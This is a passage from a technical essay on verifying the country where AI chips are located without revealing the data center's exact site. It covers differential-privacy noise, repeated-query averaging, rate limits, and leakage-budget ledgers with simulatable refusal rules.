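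| ε | Chance of a false answer | Largest change in the odds | Average bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 1.1 times | 0.002 |
| 1 | 27% | 2.7 times | 0.16 |
| 2 | 12% | 7.4 times | 0.47 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 99 times | 0.92 |

In the country with forty equally likely data centers, an exact yes to a question about a region containing twenty of them would eliminate the other twenty. After a noisy yes at ε = 1, each site inside the region has a 3.7% chance of being the right one, up from 2.5%, and each site outside still has a 1.3% chance.

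### The verifier needs the fact that the noise hides

Surveys can tolerate this much noise because the researcher is studying a population. With the two-coin method, if a share Y of all respondents say yes, the true share is about 2(Y − 0.25). The false answers largely cancel out, so the researcher doesn't need to know which ones they were. Erlingsson and colleagues built RAPPOR for this kind of work, and Google used it to collect statistics on browser settings from about 14 million Chrome users.

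A regulator could use the same method to estimate what share of 10,000 separate buyers had moved their chips abroad, with a typical error of about 0.9 percentage points, but it would not know which buyers to investigate.

A location check has to establish a fact about one site. Suppose a regulator checks 1,000 sites, of which 10 have moved abroad. At ε = 1, about 7 of those 10 fail the check, but the noise also causes about 266 of the 990 sites that have not moved to fail. If the regulator inspects every site that fails, the operators of those 266 sites have to reveal the exact addresses that the noise was meant to protect.

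With a 1% error rate, only about 10 honest sites fail. That error rate requires ε = 4.6, at which a "yes" multiplies the odds that the site is inside the region by 99, so the answer reveals nearly as much as an exact one.

No design can avoid this conflict for a single yes-or-no answer, because the definition limits how different the answers from any two places may be, including one in Malaysia and one in China. *Geo-Indistinguishability* (Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) made the same point about phone users. If one person's location is the whole secret, ordinary differential privacy would require any change in it to have almost no effect on the output, making the output useless to a service that needs to know roughly where the person is.

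### Repetition removes fresh noise

If the operator draws new noise for every check, the verifier can repeat the question and take the majority answer. Each yes multiplies the odds that the site is inside the region by e^ε, and each no divides them by the same amount. At ε = 1, 44 checks on a site inside the region typically return about 32 yeses and 12 noes. The difference of 20 multiplies the odds by e²⁰, or almost 500 million.

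Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent random events, limits the chance that the majority is wrong. If each of n answers is true with probability p,

P(majority wrong) ≤ e^(−2n(p − ½)²)

At ε = 1, p is 0.731, and 44 answers bring the limit below 1%. The inequality overestimates the number needed, and an exact calculation shows that 23 answers are enough. A verifier that asks every week would have 23 answers in less than six months.

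Erlingsson and colleagues give a more extreme example. If someone using the two-coin method answers the same question 100 times and says yes 75 times, the chance that the true answer is no is about 1 in 7 × 10²³.

A smaller ε slows the verifier down, since halving ε roughly quadruples the number of answers the verifier needs. At ε = 0.1, the verifier needs about 3,700 answers, by Hoeffding's inequality. Weekly checks of one chip would take 71 years to produce that many, but a data center with 3,700 chips could produce them in a day if every chip answered separately.

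The verifier doesn't have to settle one question before moving to the next. Finding one square kilometer on the example map of the United States takes about 23 bits. At ε = 1, each answer gives at most 0.16 bits on average, so the search needs at least about 143 answers instead of 23, or about six times as many.

### Adding up the epsilons

Composition theorems give the total privacy loss from a series of noisy answers, whether they answer one repeated question or different questions about the same site. *Differentially Private Range Subgraph Counting* (2026) states the two usual forms. In basic composition, the epsilons add, so k answers at ε each have a total of kε. One hundred answers at ε = 0.1 have a total of 10.

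A total of 10 allows the odds to change by a factor of about 22,000. With randomized response, that would happen only if all 100 answers pointed the same way, which is extremely unlikely when each is false 47.5% of the time. Advanced composition sets such freak results aside. It allows the guarantee to fail by a small amount δ (delta), which is added to the right-hand side of the inequality, and gives a total of

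kε²/2 + ε√(2k ln(1/δ))

For 100 answers at ε = 0.1 and a δ of one in a million, this comes to 0.5 + 5.3, or about 5.8. An older, looser version of the theorem gives 6.3. Both are well below the 10 that basic composition gives, but at these settings basic composition gives the lower total for series of up to 30 answers.

Both totals are worst-case limits, and the verifier usually learns much less. On average, the 100 answers reveal about as much as one answer at ε = 1. They serve neither party well, because the operator has to accept a worst-case total of at least 5.8, while the verifier's majority vote is still wrong almost a third of the time.

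Better accounting of privacy loss cannot stop the total from growing. *A Bernstein-Type Variance-Adaptive PMW Mechanism for DP Query Release* (2026) notes that sharper accounting theorems do not reduce the number of noisy measurements, and gives this as a reason to reuse earlier answers.

### The test on Skout

Similar noise has failed in practice. Skout, an app for meeting people nearby, rounded distances up to the next half mile and sometimes deliberately gave the wrong value. Argyros and colleagues found that the app consistently displayed half a mile at true distances of 0.3 miles or less, but sometimes displayed the wrong distance between 0.4 and 0.6 miles. These errors around the half-mile boundary fitted a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 63 m.

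This was a sensible design for ordinary users, who are rarely exactly half a mile apart and so nearly always saw the right distance. But an attacker using yes-or-no answers to halve the search area had to ask about points near the boundary, where the answers were least reliable, and one wrong answer would send the search into the wrong half.

The researchers got around the noise in three steps:

1. They used two accounts of their own to measure how often Skout gave a wrong distance at each range.
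2. They used the rounded distances to confine the target to a circle with a radius of about 160 m.
3. They collected answers from 600 points around the half-mile boundary. For each place where the target could be, they calculated how likely that whole set of answers would be, and chose the place with the highest likelihood.

In 100 attacks on a test account at random places in New York, the estimate was off by 37.4 m on average. Each attack took about 1,400 questions, almost 70 times as many as the attack on Facebook. The researchers considered this defense the hardest to break of any they encountered, but they could spread the questions over as many accounts as they liked.

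Skout also had a partial defense against repeated queries. Queries from points close together nearly always got the same answer, right or wrong, so asking many times from one spot did not help. But the noise depended on the attacker's position, so the attacker could get a new sample from each new position far enough from the others.

A verifier allowed to draw its own regions could collect answers from 600 positions by shifting the boundary a little for each question, but a verifier with ten fixed landmarks and one distance limit could not.

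### Protection that weakens with distance

An operator may be willing to reveal which part of the country its site is in, as long as the exact place stays hidden. Andrés and colleagues designed geo-indistinguishability for this situation. The limit on what a report reveals now depends on the distance d between the two places being compared:

P(report from place 1) ≤ e^(εd) × P(report from place 2)

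Epsilon is now measured per kilometer. For example, when a person in Paris looks for a restaurant, the service can tell that the person is in Paris rather than London, but not which part of Paris.

Suppose the operator wants places 50 km apart to stay within a factor of 2 of each other. Then ε is (ln 2)/50, or about 0.014 per kilometer. The factor doubles with every further 50 km:

| Distance between two places | Largest change in the odds |
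|---|---|
| 1 km | 1.01 times |
| 10 km | 1.15 times |
| 50 km | 2 times |
| 100 km | 4 times |
| 500 km | 1,024 times |

To achieve this, the operator reports a false position drawn from a planar Laplace distribution, which is centered on the true site and becomes exponentially less dense with distance. The operator picks a random direction, then a random distance r such that the probability of a distance of at most r is

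1 − (1 + εr)e^(−εr)

The average distance is 2/ε, or 144 km in this example. One report in twenty is more than 340 km from the site.

That is a lot of noise for rather modest protection, and each new report weakens that protection. Andrés and colleagues prove that n independent reports of the same place have a combined privacy parameter of nε when each has ε. After 25 reports, the factor for places 50 km apart rises from 2 to 2²⁵, or about 34 million. The average of the 25 reported positions is typically about 31 km from the site (35 km root mean square). To keep the factor at 2 over all 25 reports, the operator would have to move each one by an average of 3,600 km.

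Tests on real movements show the same weakness. Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025), in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, studied a public dataset of 100,000 people's movements over 75 days in an unnamed part of Japan. They identified the city as Nagoya, then added planar Laplace noise to every position, at a setting based on a 1 km radius. Nagoya was still clearly the best match. The noise made people's homes only somewhat harder to locate, and they warn that repeated visits to the same place can still reveal identifying information. A data center is in the same place for every report, so it is even more exposed.

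An attacker with outside knowledge can identify a site from even a single noisy report. Andrés and colleagues imagine an attacker who knows that someone is at an airport, but not which one. Any report accurate enough to reveal the city also reveals the airport. A map of known data centers has the same effect. If the nearest alternative site is 500 km away, blurring the position by 144 km does little to hide which site it is.

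### Deep inside a country and near its border

The false position is useful for checking a country only if it falls on the same side of the border as the site. For a straight border and the noise in this example, the chance that it falls on the wrong side is:

| Distance from site to border | Chance that the report is across the border |
|---|---|
| 50 km | 30% |
| 100 km | 17% |
| 200 km | 5% |
| 500 km | 0.1% |

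A data center in Kansas could therefore give fairly strong evidence of which country it is in with one such report. If the reported point is 500 km from the nearest border, a site at that point is at least 1,024 times as likely to produce the report as any site abroad.

A site 50 km inside the border would fail almost one check in three, and a smuggler 50 km outside it would pass almost one in three. In Singapore, at least 98% of reports would fall outside the country, because the noise is far larger than the country. Verification matters most near borders and in small countries, since chips need to travel only a short way to leave. Moving stray reports back inside the border would stop honest sites from failing, but smugglers would then pass too.

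Someone also has to draw the noise honestly. An operator that draws its own noise could pick a convenient point well inside the country and claim it was random. A verifier would have to know the true position before adding the noise. Sealed hardware or an intermediary could draw it instead, but this raises the same trust problems as having them handle timings.

For checking a site's country, a grid cut along the border is better than random noise because it never puts the site in the wrong country. A zero-knowledge proof like the one Ernstberger and colleagues built also needs no noise. Unlike both, a planar Laplace report never rules out a place completely, but this advantage is worth little to an operator that has to prove its country anyway.

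### Noise drawn once and kept

Averaging removes noise only if each answer has new noise. Erlingsson and colleagues therefore have each user's computer draw a noisy answer once, store it as a "permanent randomized response", and use it in place of the true answer from then on. If the stored answer has an ε of ln 3, the total privacy loss stays at ln 3 no matter how many reports are sent, because a verifier that sees all of them learns only the stored answer.

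RAPPOR adds a second layer of fresh noise to each report so that nobody can track a user by a distinctive stored answer. This layer would add little to a location check, because the chip signs its replies and the verifier already knows which chip it is.

Storing a separate answer for each question solves only part of the problem, because the privacy loss still adds up across different questions. If the verifier asks about ten regions, the total loss is 10ε. The operator is better protected if it draws one false position, stores it, and calculates every answer from it. The total loss then stays at ε for all questions, including ones the verifier invents later. A verifier that halves the country 23 times would find a square kilometer around the false position, and further questions would bring it no closer to the site.

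Sun and colleagues tested a defense of this type against their attack on lists of nearby users. They added noise to the stored locations before the service calculated the lists, and kept each false position within a limited area so that the lists remained useful. At a low ε, fewer than 3% of attacks came within 100 m of the target, compared with more than 90% in most tests without the defense. However, an attack that came only within 1 km counted as a failure, though that would be close enough to find a large data center.

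Stored noise can fail the verifier in a different way if the questions are adaptive. In *Separating Oblivious and Adaptive Differential Privacy under Continual Observation*, Bun, Gaboardi and Wagaman (2026) study an artificial task in which a program holds a secret list of bits. At each step, the program must output a list that slightly resembles the secret but doesn't resemble any of the other lists it has received so far, beyond what those lists share with the secret. If those other lists are fixed in advance, one stored noisy copy of the secret works for a number of steps that grows exponentially with the secret's length.

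An opponent who sees each output can use it as the next list to avoid, which forces the program to draw fresh noise. Bun and colleagues prove that no program can then meet their privacy standard and stay accurate for more than a fixed number of steps, however long the secret is. They also cite an earlier proof that a purely ε-private program stays private when the opponent adapts. For a location check, this suggests that stored noise can keep protecting the site against adaptive questions, but the verifier can't count on the answers staying accurate. Their task is too artificial to show how quickly real region answers would become inaccurate.

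Storing the answer also makes every error permanent. If the stored answer is a yes or no with a 1% error rate, one honest site in a hundred fails every check until it moves, and one smuggler in a hundred passes every check. Asking again returns the same answer, so the verifier would have to inspect the sites that fail.

### One draw for the whole site

All the chips in a building have to share the same noise, because a verifier can average out noise that differs from chip to chip. Suppose that 10,000 chips in one data center each store their own randomized response at ε = 0.1, so that each is almost as likely to give a false answer as a true one. The majority answer is still wrong less than one time in a million. If each chip instead stores its own false position from the planar Laplace example, the average of all 10,000 positions is typically 1.6 km from the site. The verifier needs only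 one round of checks, so making each chip always repeat the same answer doesn't prevent this.

Erlingsson and colleagues saw this problem with people who use several devices, each of which draws its own permanent response. They suggest sharing one response across a user's account. Andrés and colleagues describe the same problem in general terms. If several secret locations are the same place, each separate report reveals more about that place.

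All the chips in a data center should use one false position that the operator stores centrally. Any other company renting space in the same building should use that position too, or the verifier can combine the companies' reports. The site also has to give every verifier the same false position. If a regulator, a chipmaker and an auditor each received a separately drawn position, they would have three independent samples between them.

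If thousands of chips report the same false position, the verifier can tell that they are probably in the same building. The site's address stays hidden, but the verifier learns how much computing the operator has in one place, which may be the main thing the operator wants to hide.

### When the chips move

A permanent response protects a value that does not change, but Erlingsson and colleagues warn that this protection weakens if the value changes predictably. In their extreme example, someone reports their age in days. Each new answer is about a different number, but all the numbers reveal the same birthday.

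If chips move to another country, the operator has to draw a new false position around the new site. Keeping the old one would hide the move that the check exists to detect. The new report shows that the chips have probably moved, and the old reports reveal no more about the old site than they did before.

After a short move, by contrast, the operator should keep the old false position. If the operator moves the chips to a new building 2 km away and draws a new false position, the verifier has two independent reports of almost the same place. In the earlier example, this raises the factor for places 50 km apart from 2 to 4. The 2 km error from keeping the old position hardly matters beside noise that averages 144 km.

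The operator also shouldn't reuse the same offset when the chips move to a new site, because the reported point would then move exactly as far as the chips and in the same direction. A country with forty known data centers has 1,560 possible moves between them, and few are likely to share both distance and direction, so a single move could identify both sites.

A grid can define which moves count as short. The parties first snap the site to a fixed point in its grid cell, then draw one false position for each cell and use it for every building there. A move within the cell doesn't change the false position, and companies that share a building automatically share the noise. Even if someone mistakenly draws fresh noise for every check, the verifier can recover only the cell's fixed point by averaging the answers.

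## How should rate limits and a leakage budget be set?

A verifier that can choose new regions learns more the longer it can keep asking, unless every answer is based on a grid or stored noise. Without either safeguard, the agreement has to limit the questions themselves. A rate limit caps how many questions the verifier may ask in a given period, and a leakage budget caps how much the answers about one site may reveal in total.

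### How long a rate limit delays a search

Argyros and colleagues note that a lower bound on the number of queries an attacker needs shows how well a rate limit can work. Their attack on Facebook took about 20 queries and three seconds. At one query every five minutes, it would have taken 100 minutes, by which time the person being tracked might have left, whereas a data center would still be there.

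The table applies different rates to three searches from earlier sections.

| Rate | Pick one of 40 listed sites (6 answers) | Find 1 km² in the United States (23 answers) | The same search with noise at ε = 1 (at least 143 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every five minutes | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 12 hours |
| One a day | 6 days | 23 days | 5 months |
| One a week | 6 weeks | 23 weeks | 2.7 years |
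| One a month | 6 months | 2 years | 12 years |
| One a year | 6 years | 23 years | 143 years |

Even two new questions a year add up to 20 in ten years, enough to narrow a site's location from the whole United States to less than 8 km². An operator that wants to allow no more than four halvings of the search area in ten years has to limit the verifier to one new question every two and a half years. Writing a lifetime cap of four questions into the agreement would be simpler.

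The delay is still useful because if the verifier's circles close in on one district over several months, the operator can object before the search is finished. A rate limit also reduces the number of round-trip times that a landmark's host can collect. Quarterly checks produce 40 readings in ten years, compared with 520 for weekly checks. Under the earlier assumptions about queuing, the fastest of 40 readings would still overstate the distance by only 2.5 km on average, so the limit is a weak defense against a host that keeps its logs.

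Rate limits work better for targets that move, though they don't make such targets much harder to find a single time. In *Location Proximity Attacks against Mobile Targets*, Wang, Hou and colleagues studied a target that wanders at random along a line of n places. At each time step, the attacker can ask whether the target is at one place. They proved that the best strategy needs between about n/3 and n/2 questions for a 50% chance of success. An attacker working along the line would also need about n/2 questions to have the same chance of finding a target that stood still.

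Movement helps protect a target because the result of a search goes out of date. The researchers also tested their strategies on the recorded routes of Beijing taxis, with the city divided into 884 squares 500 m wide and a question about every three minutes. In *Location privacy*, Ochoa reports that the better strategy took 134 steps, or 6.6 hours, to reach a 50% chance of finding the taxi, which could be in another square three minutes later. If each answer let a verifier rule out half of the remaining squares on the same map, it would find a fixed site in ten answers, or half an hour, and the result would stay correct for years.

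### Limiting how fast the questions can move

Another kind of limit restricts how far apart consecutive requests can be. *MaxPace* (Hallgren, Ochoa and Sabelfeld) describes such a rule for apps that tell users whether someone is nearby. If a user's claimed positions imply travel above an agreed speed, the app returns a useless reply to that request and to all later ones until it resets the user's account. An attacker therefore has to stay within that speed, so the area each request checks mostly overlaps the previous one.

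Without a speed limit, an attacker who asked five times a second, checking a circle of 100 m radius each time, could search 565 km² in an hour. A walking-speed limit reduced that to 0.75 km², or 753 times less. The benefit depends heavily on the settings, and with a highway speed limit and a 10 m circle, the reduction was only 4.8 times. Resetting the account every 15 minutes, so that honest travelers could use the app again after a flight, raised the area at walking speed to 0.88 km².

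The analysis assumes that the target stays still, which fits a data center. It also assumes that attackers don't work together, which may not hold for a regulator and a chipmaker. More importantly, Hallgren and colleagues say that speed limits give little protection once the attacker has confined the target to one circle, which is where a location check usually begins.

Suppose an agreement lets a verifier move the center of its circle, which has a radius of 80 km, by at most 10 km a month. After sixteen moves in one direction, the circle no longer overlaps its original area, so the answer must have changed from yes to no at some point. That change confines the site to a crescent at most 10 km wide and about 1,600 km² in area. The verifier can then move the circle in another direction to cut the crescent into shorter pieces. The speed limit delays the search by a year or two, much as a monthly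 rate limit would.

### Choosing a unit for the budget

A lifetime cap on the number of questions is easy to enforce but measures leakage badly, since one question can reveal almost nothing and another can identify the site. The parties could measure the leakage itself in several ways:

| Unit | Example of a limit | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Bits | At most 2 bits in total | What is in the area that remains |
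| Feasible area | At least 100,000 km² | Whether most of that area is empty |
| Candidate sites | At least ten left | Sites that are not on the list, and sites that are likelier than others |
| Best guess | At most a 10% chance of being right | Errors in the estimate of what the verifier already knows |
| Epsilon | At most 2 in total | Exact answers, and the size of the area that remains |

Bits and area can both be misleading when data centers cluster. For example, a country of 400,000 km² might have forty data centers, 39 of them near the coast. Two answers that place a chip in the inland quarter reveal 2 bits about its position on the map and leave 100,000 km² to search. But they leave only one plausible site, so someone with a list of data centers learns log2 40, or about 5.3, bits.

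The parties also have to decide whether to limit the average leakage or the worst case. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies using Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (Mardziel, Magill and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the difference with an advertiser that asks whether a person's birthday falls in a particular week. The question reveals 0.14 bits on average, because the answer is usually no. A yes reveals 5.7 bits and raises the advertiser's chance of guessing the exact day to one in seven, compared with about 0.5% averaged over both answers. A budget that counted only the average leakage would let a verifier try one small region after another, using little of the budget each time, until it got a yes.

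Mardziel and colleagues' software keeps a model of what each questioner believes, as a probability for every possible secret. It answers a question only if no possible answer would raise any of these probabilities above a threshold. This works well when some candidates are much more likely than others. For example, if ten sites remain but sales records make one of them 90% likely, a limit based only on the number of sites would miss the risk. A weakness is that the operator has to estimate what the verifier knew at the start. Mardziel and colleagues suggest keeping several estimates and answering only if the threshold holds under all of them.

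Epsilon avoids this problem because it limits how much the odds can change, whatever the verifier already knew. With forty equally likely sites and a total epsilon of 2, no site's probability can rise from 2.5% to more than 16%. But an exact answer rules some places out completely, which no finite epsilon permits, so the first one would exceed any budget. Epsilon therefore suits noisy reports, while exact region answers need a minimum area and a minimum number of candidate sites. If some candidates are much likelier than others, a limit on the probability that the verifier's best guess is right should replace the minimum number.

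For the minimum area, the parties could start from what advocates promise. A 50-mile circle covers about 20,000 km², so a verifier that has promised to learn nothing more precise should accept that as a floor. If the verifier already knows the country, the most that exact answers can then reveal is log2(area of the country / floor):

| Country | Area | Budget with a 20,000 km² floor | Budget with a 100,000 km² floor |
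|---|---|---|---|
| United States (example map) | 8,000,000 km² | 8.6 bits | 6.3 bits |
| Malaysia | 330,000 km² | 4.0 bits | 1.7 bits |
| Singapore | 740 km² | None | None |

The number of candidate sites may reduce these budgets further. If Malaysia had forty equally likely sites and the operator wanted at least ten to remain possible, the answers could reveal at most 2 bits about which site it was, even with the lower area floor.

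### Testing both answers before replying

To enforce the floors, someone has to keep a ledger for the site and test each new question before answering it. The test has four steps:

1. Begin with the area the verifier already knows about, such as the country, and the candidate sites in it.
2. When a question arrives, calculate the area and the candidates that would remain after a yes, and again after a no. Ignore an answer that earlier ones have made impossible.
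3. If either result is below a floor, refuse to answer.
4. Otherwise, give the true answer and record the new feasible area.

Suppose the feasible area is 400,000 km² and the floor is 100,000 km². The verifier asks whether the site is in a region that contains 50,000 km² of the feasible area and leaves 350,000 km² outside. If the site is outside the region, the true answer is no, which would reveal only 0.2 bits. The operator may be tempted to give that answer and to refuse only if the site is inside.

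A verifier that knows the operator's rule could then conclude from the refusal that the site is inside the 50,000 km² region, which is what a yes would have revealed. The operator must therefore refuse this question wherever the site is, even though a no would have done little harm.

Databases that hold several secrets have the same problem. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give an example from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. A database contains three secret numbers, and its auditor refuses any question whose answer would reveal one of them. A user asks for their sum, which is 15, and then for the largest number, which the auditor refuses to give. Given the sum, the largest number would reveal the others only if all three were 5, so the user can infer all three from the refusal.

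In another of Nissim's examples, a refusal becomes more revealing when the user combines it with a later answer. Each secret is a number between 0 and 100, and the auditor must not let anyone learn a secret to within 1. The auditor refuses to give the sum of the first two numbers, so the user can infer that both are very close to 0 or both are very close to 100. It then reveals that the second and third numbers add up to 50. The second number therefore cannot be close to 100, so the first two are between 0 and 1, and the third is between 49 and 50.

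The solution that Shmatikov teaches is called simulatable auditing and comes from a 2005 paper by Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Nissim. An auditor is simulatable if anyone who knows the earlier questions and answers can predict whether it will refuse the next question, so a refusal reveals nothing new about the secret. The four steps above meet this condition because the test never uses the site's true position.

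Mardziel and colleagues adopt the same principle and show how easily a harmless-looking answer can make the next one revealing. In their example, an advertiser asks a man's software whether his birthday is in the next seven days, which are days 260 to 266 of the year. The software says no. The next day, the advertiser asks about days 261 to 267. Only day 267 is new, so a yes would reveal the exact birthday. The man was born on day 270, so the true answer is no, which would rule out just one more day. His software still has to refuse to answer, because if it refused only for people born on day 267, a refusal would reveal their birthday.

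### What the test allows

Every new answer that passes the test removes an area at least as large as the floor. Starting from 400,000 km² with a floor of 100,000 km², the verifier can get at most three informative answers. It gets three if each answer rules out 100,000 km², but only two if each answer halves the remaining area. In either case, the verifier learns no more than 2 bits.

Once the feasible area is less than twice the floor, any question that divides it would leave at least one part below the floor, so the leakage budget is used up. For example, if the first question splits the 400,000 km² into 250,000 and 150,000 km² and the site is in the smaller part, the operator has to refuse every later question that would narrow the area.

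The ledger must include everything the verifier receives, not just the official answer. If the verifier gets a round-trip time of 0.5 ms, the site must be within 50 km of the landmark, in an area of at most 7,900 km². Testing every possible reply includes testing the shortest possible timing, so an unpadded timing from a nearby landmark would usually fail the test. A ledger of region answers is of little use unless the operator pads its replies or withholds the timings from the verifier.

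### Software that keeps such a ledger

Guria and colleagues built this kind of test into their program ANOSY. In the earlier grid example, with a floor of 100 positions, it answers the question about (200, 200) but then refuses the one about (400, 200) because the answer could leave a single position. It could safely answer a question about (300, 200), since a yes would leave 5,101 positions and a no would leave 15,100.

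ANOSY approximates each shape with rectangles that fit inside it, so it never overestimates how many positions remain. One rectangle inside the diamond around (200, 200) holds only 6,837 of the diamond's 20,201 positions. Underestimating protects the secret but makes the program refuse earlier than necessary.

The researchers counted how many answers a simulated advertiser got before the program had to refuse a question. The advertiser asked whether a user was near each of 50 restaurants, with the user and the restaurants at random points on a 400 by 400 grid. With one rectangle per shape, the advertiser got three to seven answers in each of 20 runs. The maximum rose to 10 with three rectangles and 14 with ten. More detailed shapes did not help in every run, because their overlaps broke up into many small or empty pieces.

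Before ANOSY can use a question, it has to work out the rectangles for both answers. With one rectangle each, this took less than 5 seconds on a 2017 laptop for seven of ten shapes from a set of test questions, and 21 seconds for the slowest. With three rectangles, the slowest took 55 seconds. ANOSY does this only once per question, so later checks are quick.

Mardziel and colleagues reported that their software took from a few seconds to a few minutes when it tracked beliefs with many-sided shapes, and well under a second with rectangles. But rectangles failed completely on a question about distance, because their edges cannot follow a diagonal boundary. The software could not rule out that the questioner knew the secret, however many rectangles it used. A few eight-sided shapes solved the problem exactly.

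A location ledger could probably be simpler than either system. Those systems handle secrets with several parts, such as age, education and address, which can have trillions of combinations. The example map of the United States has only 8 million squares of 1 km², so a computer can check every square against a proposed region in seconds, which is easily fast enough for weekly checks. This also works for circles and irregular borders, which the two systems cannot represent exactly.

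ANOSY would need one change. It refuses a question if either answer would leave too few positions, even if earlier answers have already ruled that answer out. It would therefore refuse a repeated question, because the opposite answer would leave no positions. That would block the most useful question for a regulator that wants to confirm every week that a chip is still in Malaysia. Mardziel and colleagues test only the answers that are still possible, as in step 2 above.

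### Verifiers who pool their answers

Separate ledgers for a regulator and a chipmaker do not protect the site if the two share what they learn. In a square country of 400,000 km², the answers to the regulator might narrow the site to a north–south strip, and the answers to the chipmaker to an east–west strip, each of 100,000 km². Each ledger is then exactly at its floor, but together the answers place the site in the 25,000 km² where the strips overlap.

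The safest assumption is that all verifiers pool the answers they receive, so one ledger should cover them all. Mardziel and colleagues note that this makes the system less useful, because whoever asks last is refused. They suggest tracking both the pooled knowledge and each party's own knowledge, and refusing a query if either would cross the threshold. For exact answers, the pooled ledger is enough, because its feasible area is never larger than any one party's. Noisy answers also need the second check, because an unlucky false answer to one party can make the pooled estimate of the location less certain than another party's own estimate.

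A pooled ledger can also leak one verifier's answers to another. Suppose the floor is 100,000 km² and the regulator has learned that the site is in the western half of the country. The chipmaker, which knows the regulator's question but not the answer, asks whether the site is in the westernmost 150,000 km². The operator refuses because a no would leave only 50,000 km² of the western half, which is below the floor. If the regulator had learned that the site was in the east, the western half would already be ruled out and the operator could have safely said no. The chipmaker can therefore conclude from the refusal that the site is in the west.

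This happens because the refusals the chipmaker receives depend on an answer it has not seen, so the test is no longer simulatable. The operator can fix this by giving every verifier the full list of questions and answers. Sharing the list leaks nothing more under the assumption that verifiers already pool their records, and it lets each verifier predict every refusal. If a government will not let a chipmaker or a foreign regulator see its answers, the parties can instead agree in advance on one list of questions for everyone.

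### Many chips at one site

A leakage budget for each chip would be almost worthless. A verifier that knows 23 chips are in the same building can find the square kilometer it is in by asking each chip one question. Per-chip rate limits have the same loophole. If each of 10,000 chips answers one new question a year, the verifier gets an average of 27 answers a day about the building.

The ledger and the rate limit must therefore apply to the site, but this can reveal which chips are together. If the operator refuses a question about one chip because another has used up the budget, the verifier learns that the two share a building. An operator that does not mind revealing this can declare at the start which serial numbers belong to each ledger. An operator that wants to hide the grouping could agree with the verifier on one short list of fixed questions for all its chips in the country. Refusals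 would then not depend on which chips are together, although different answers to the same question would still show that some chips are apart.

Companies that share a building also need to share a ledger. Otherwise, the verifier could use a separate budget for each tenant. The building's owner could keep the ledger, but the tenants would have to accept that each company's answers reduce the budget left for the others.

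### When chips move

A ledger, like a stored false position, should carry over after a short move and restart after a long one. If it restarted after a short move, the verifier could use a second full budget on nearly the same place.

A published grid can again define which moves are short. Without grid snapping, a 2 km move within a cell can still change an old answer if a boundary lies between the two buildings. A switch from yes to no after such a short move would show that both buildings are within 2 km of that boundary. If the boundary is 500 km long, only about 1,000 km² remains for the new site.

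The operator should also keep the ledger for the old building, because if it installs new chips there a year later, the earlier answers will still be true of that address.

Some agreements might restore the budget every year, whether or not the chips have moved. For a site that stays in one place, a yearly budget is only another rate limit. At 2 bits a year, the verifier could find the right square kilometer in the United States in less than twelve years.

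### Keeping the ledger safe

A ledger that combines all the answers about a site is worth stealing, since a thief would otherwise have to break into several organizations to collect them. But the test uses only the questions and answers, so the ledger need not contain the address. If the floor is 100,000 km² and the ledger contains only these, a thief still has at least 100,000 km² to search.

A ledger may also contain other information useful to a thief. Serial numbers show which chips are together, and the questions show where the verifier has become suspicious. Raw timings could let the thief narrow the location to a much smaller area. The operator should delete the timings once it has recorded the answer, and store the serial numbers separately.

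The operator needs the true position only to answer questions that pass the test, so another party can run the test. Mardziel and colleagues suggest that the questioner could run it and supply a proof that the result is correct. A verifier could check its own questions this way before sending them, and so avoid sending any that the operator must refuse.

### When the budget is spent

Verification can continue after the budget is spent, because the verifier can still repeat earlier questions. The parties can also hold back part of the budget for investigations. In the United States, with a floor of 20,000 km², they could allow routine questions until the area that could contain the site had shrunk to 80,000 km², leaving 2 bits for investigations.

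Once the leakage budget is spent, the verifier would need an inspection, which reveals the exact address at least to the inspector. The agreement should therefore require specific evidence before an inspection. If spending the budget triggered one automatically, a verifier that wanted the address could use up its questions to get it.

Inspections can also fail. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly conspired to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly used dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers to stand in for machines already in China, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the credentials of everyone who meets them and to test that the equipment works. A verifier that has agreed to ask no more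 location questions in return for inspections needs these precautions, because it has fewer other ways to notice fraud.

### Do refusals shelter smugglers?

An enforcement agency could object that a leakage budget gives smugglers an excuse to refuse questions. A company that has diverted its chips could have a friendly verifier ask it many harmless-looking questions until the budget runs out, then refuse the one question that would expose it. Honest operators would also refuse that question once their budgets ran out, so the agency could not treat the refusal as suspicious.

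The agreement should exempt the most important question, "Is this chip still in the permitted region?", from the leakage budget. The verifier can ask it every day without narrowing the location of an honest site, as long as the region stays the same and the verifier receives only the answer. The agreement should also treat a missing or late reply as a failed check that needs an explanation. A company whose chips have left the region then can't use a spent budget to avoid the check.

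The objection is stronger when the agency doubts the answer. It may suspect that someone has copied a chip's key, or that an adversary controls a landmark, and want a second measurement from a new place. That measurement creates a new circle and has to pass the test. If it fails, the agency has to use a reserve landmark, ask the operator to consent, or justify an inspection. All of these take longer than sending another message, and a smuggler could use the delay to move chips or prepare a fake display.

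An operator that must by law answer every question can still keep a ledger of the bits its answers reveal. Mardziel and colleagues describe this as a simpler use of their system. The ledger can help distinguish an honest questioner from a malicious one. The operator could use it to show a court or a regulator's supervisor that, for example, a series of supposedly country-level checks had revealed 15 bits about a building inside the country.

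Even if the regulator already has the site's address from a license or registry, a leakage budget can limit what the chipmaker, the landmark hosts and other governments learn, as long as the regulator does not share the address with them.
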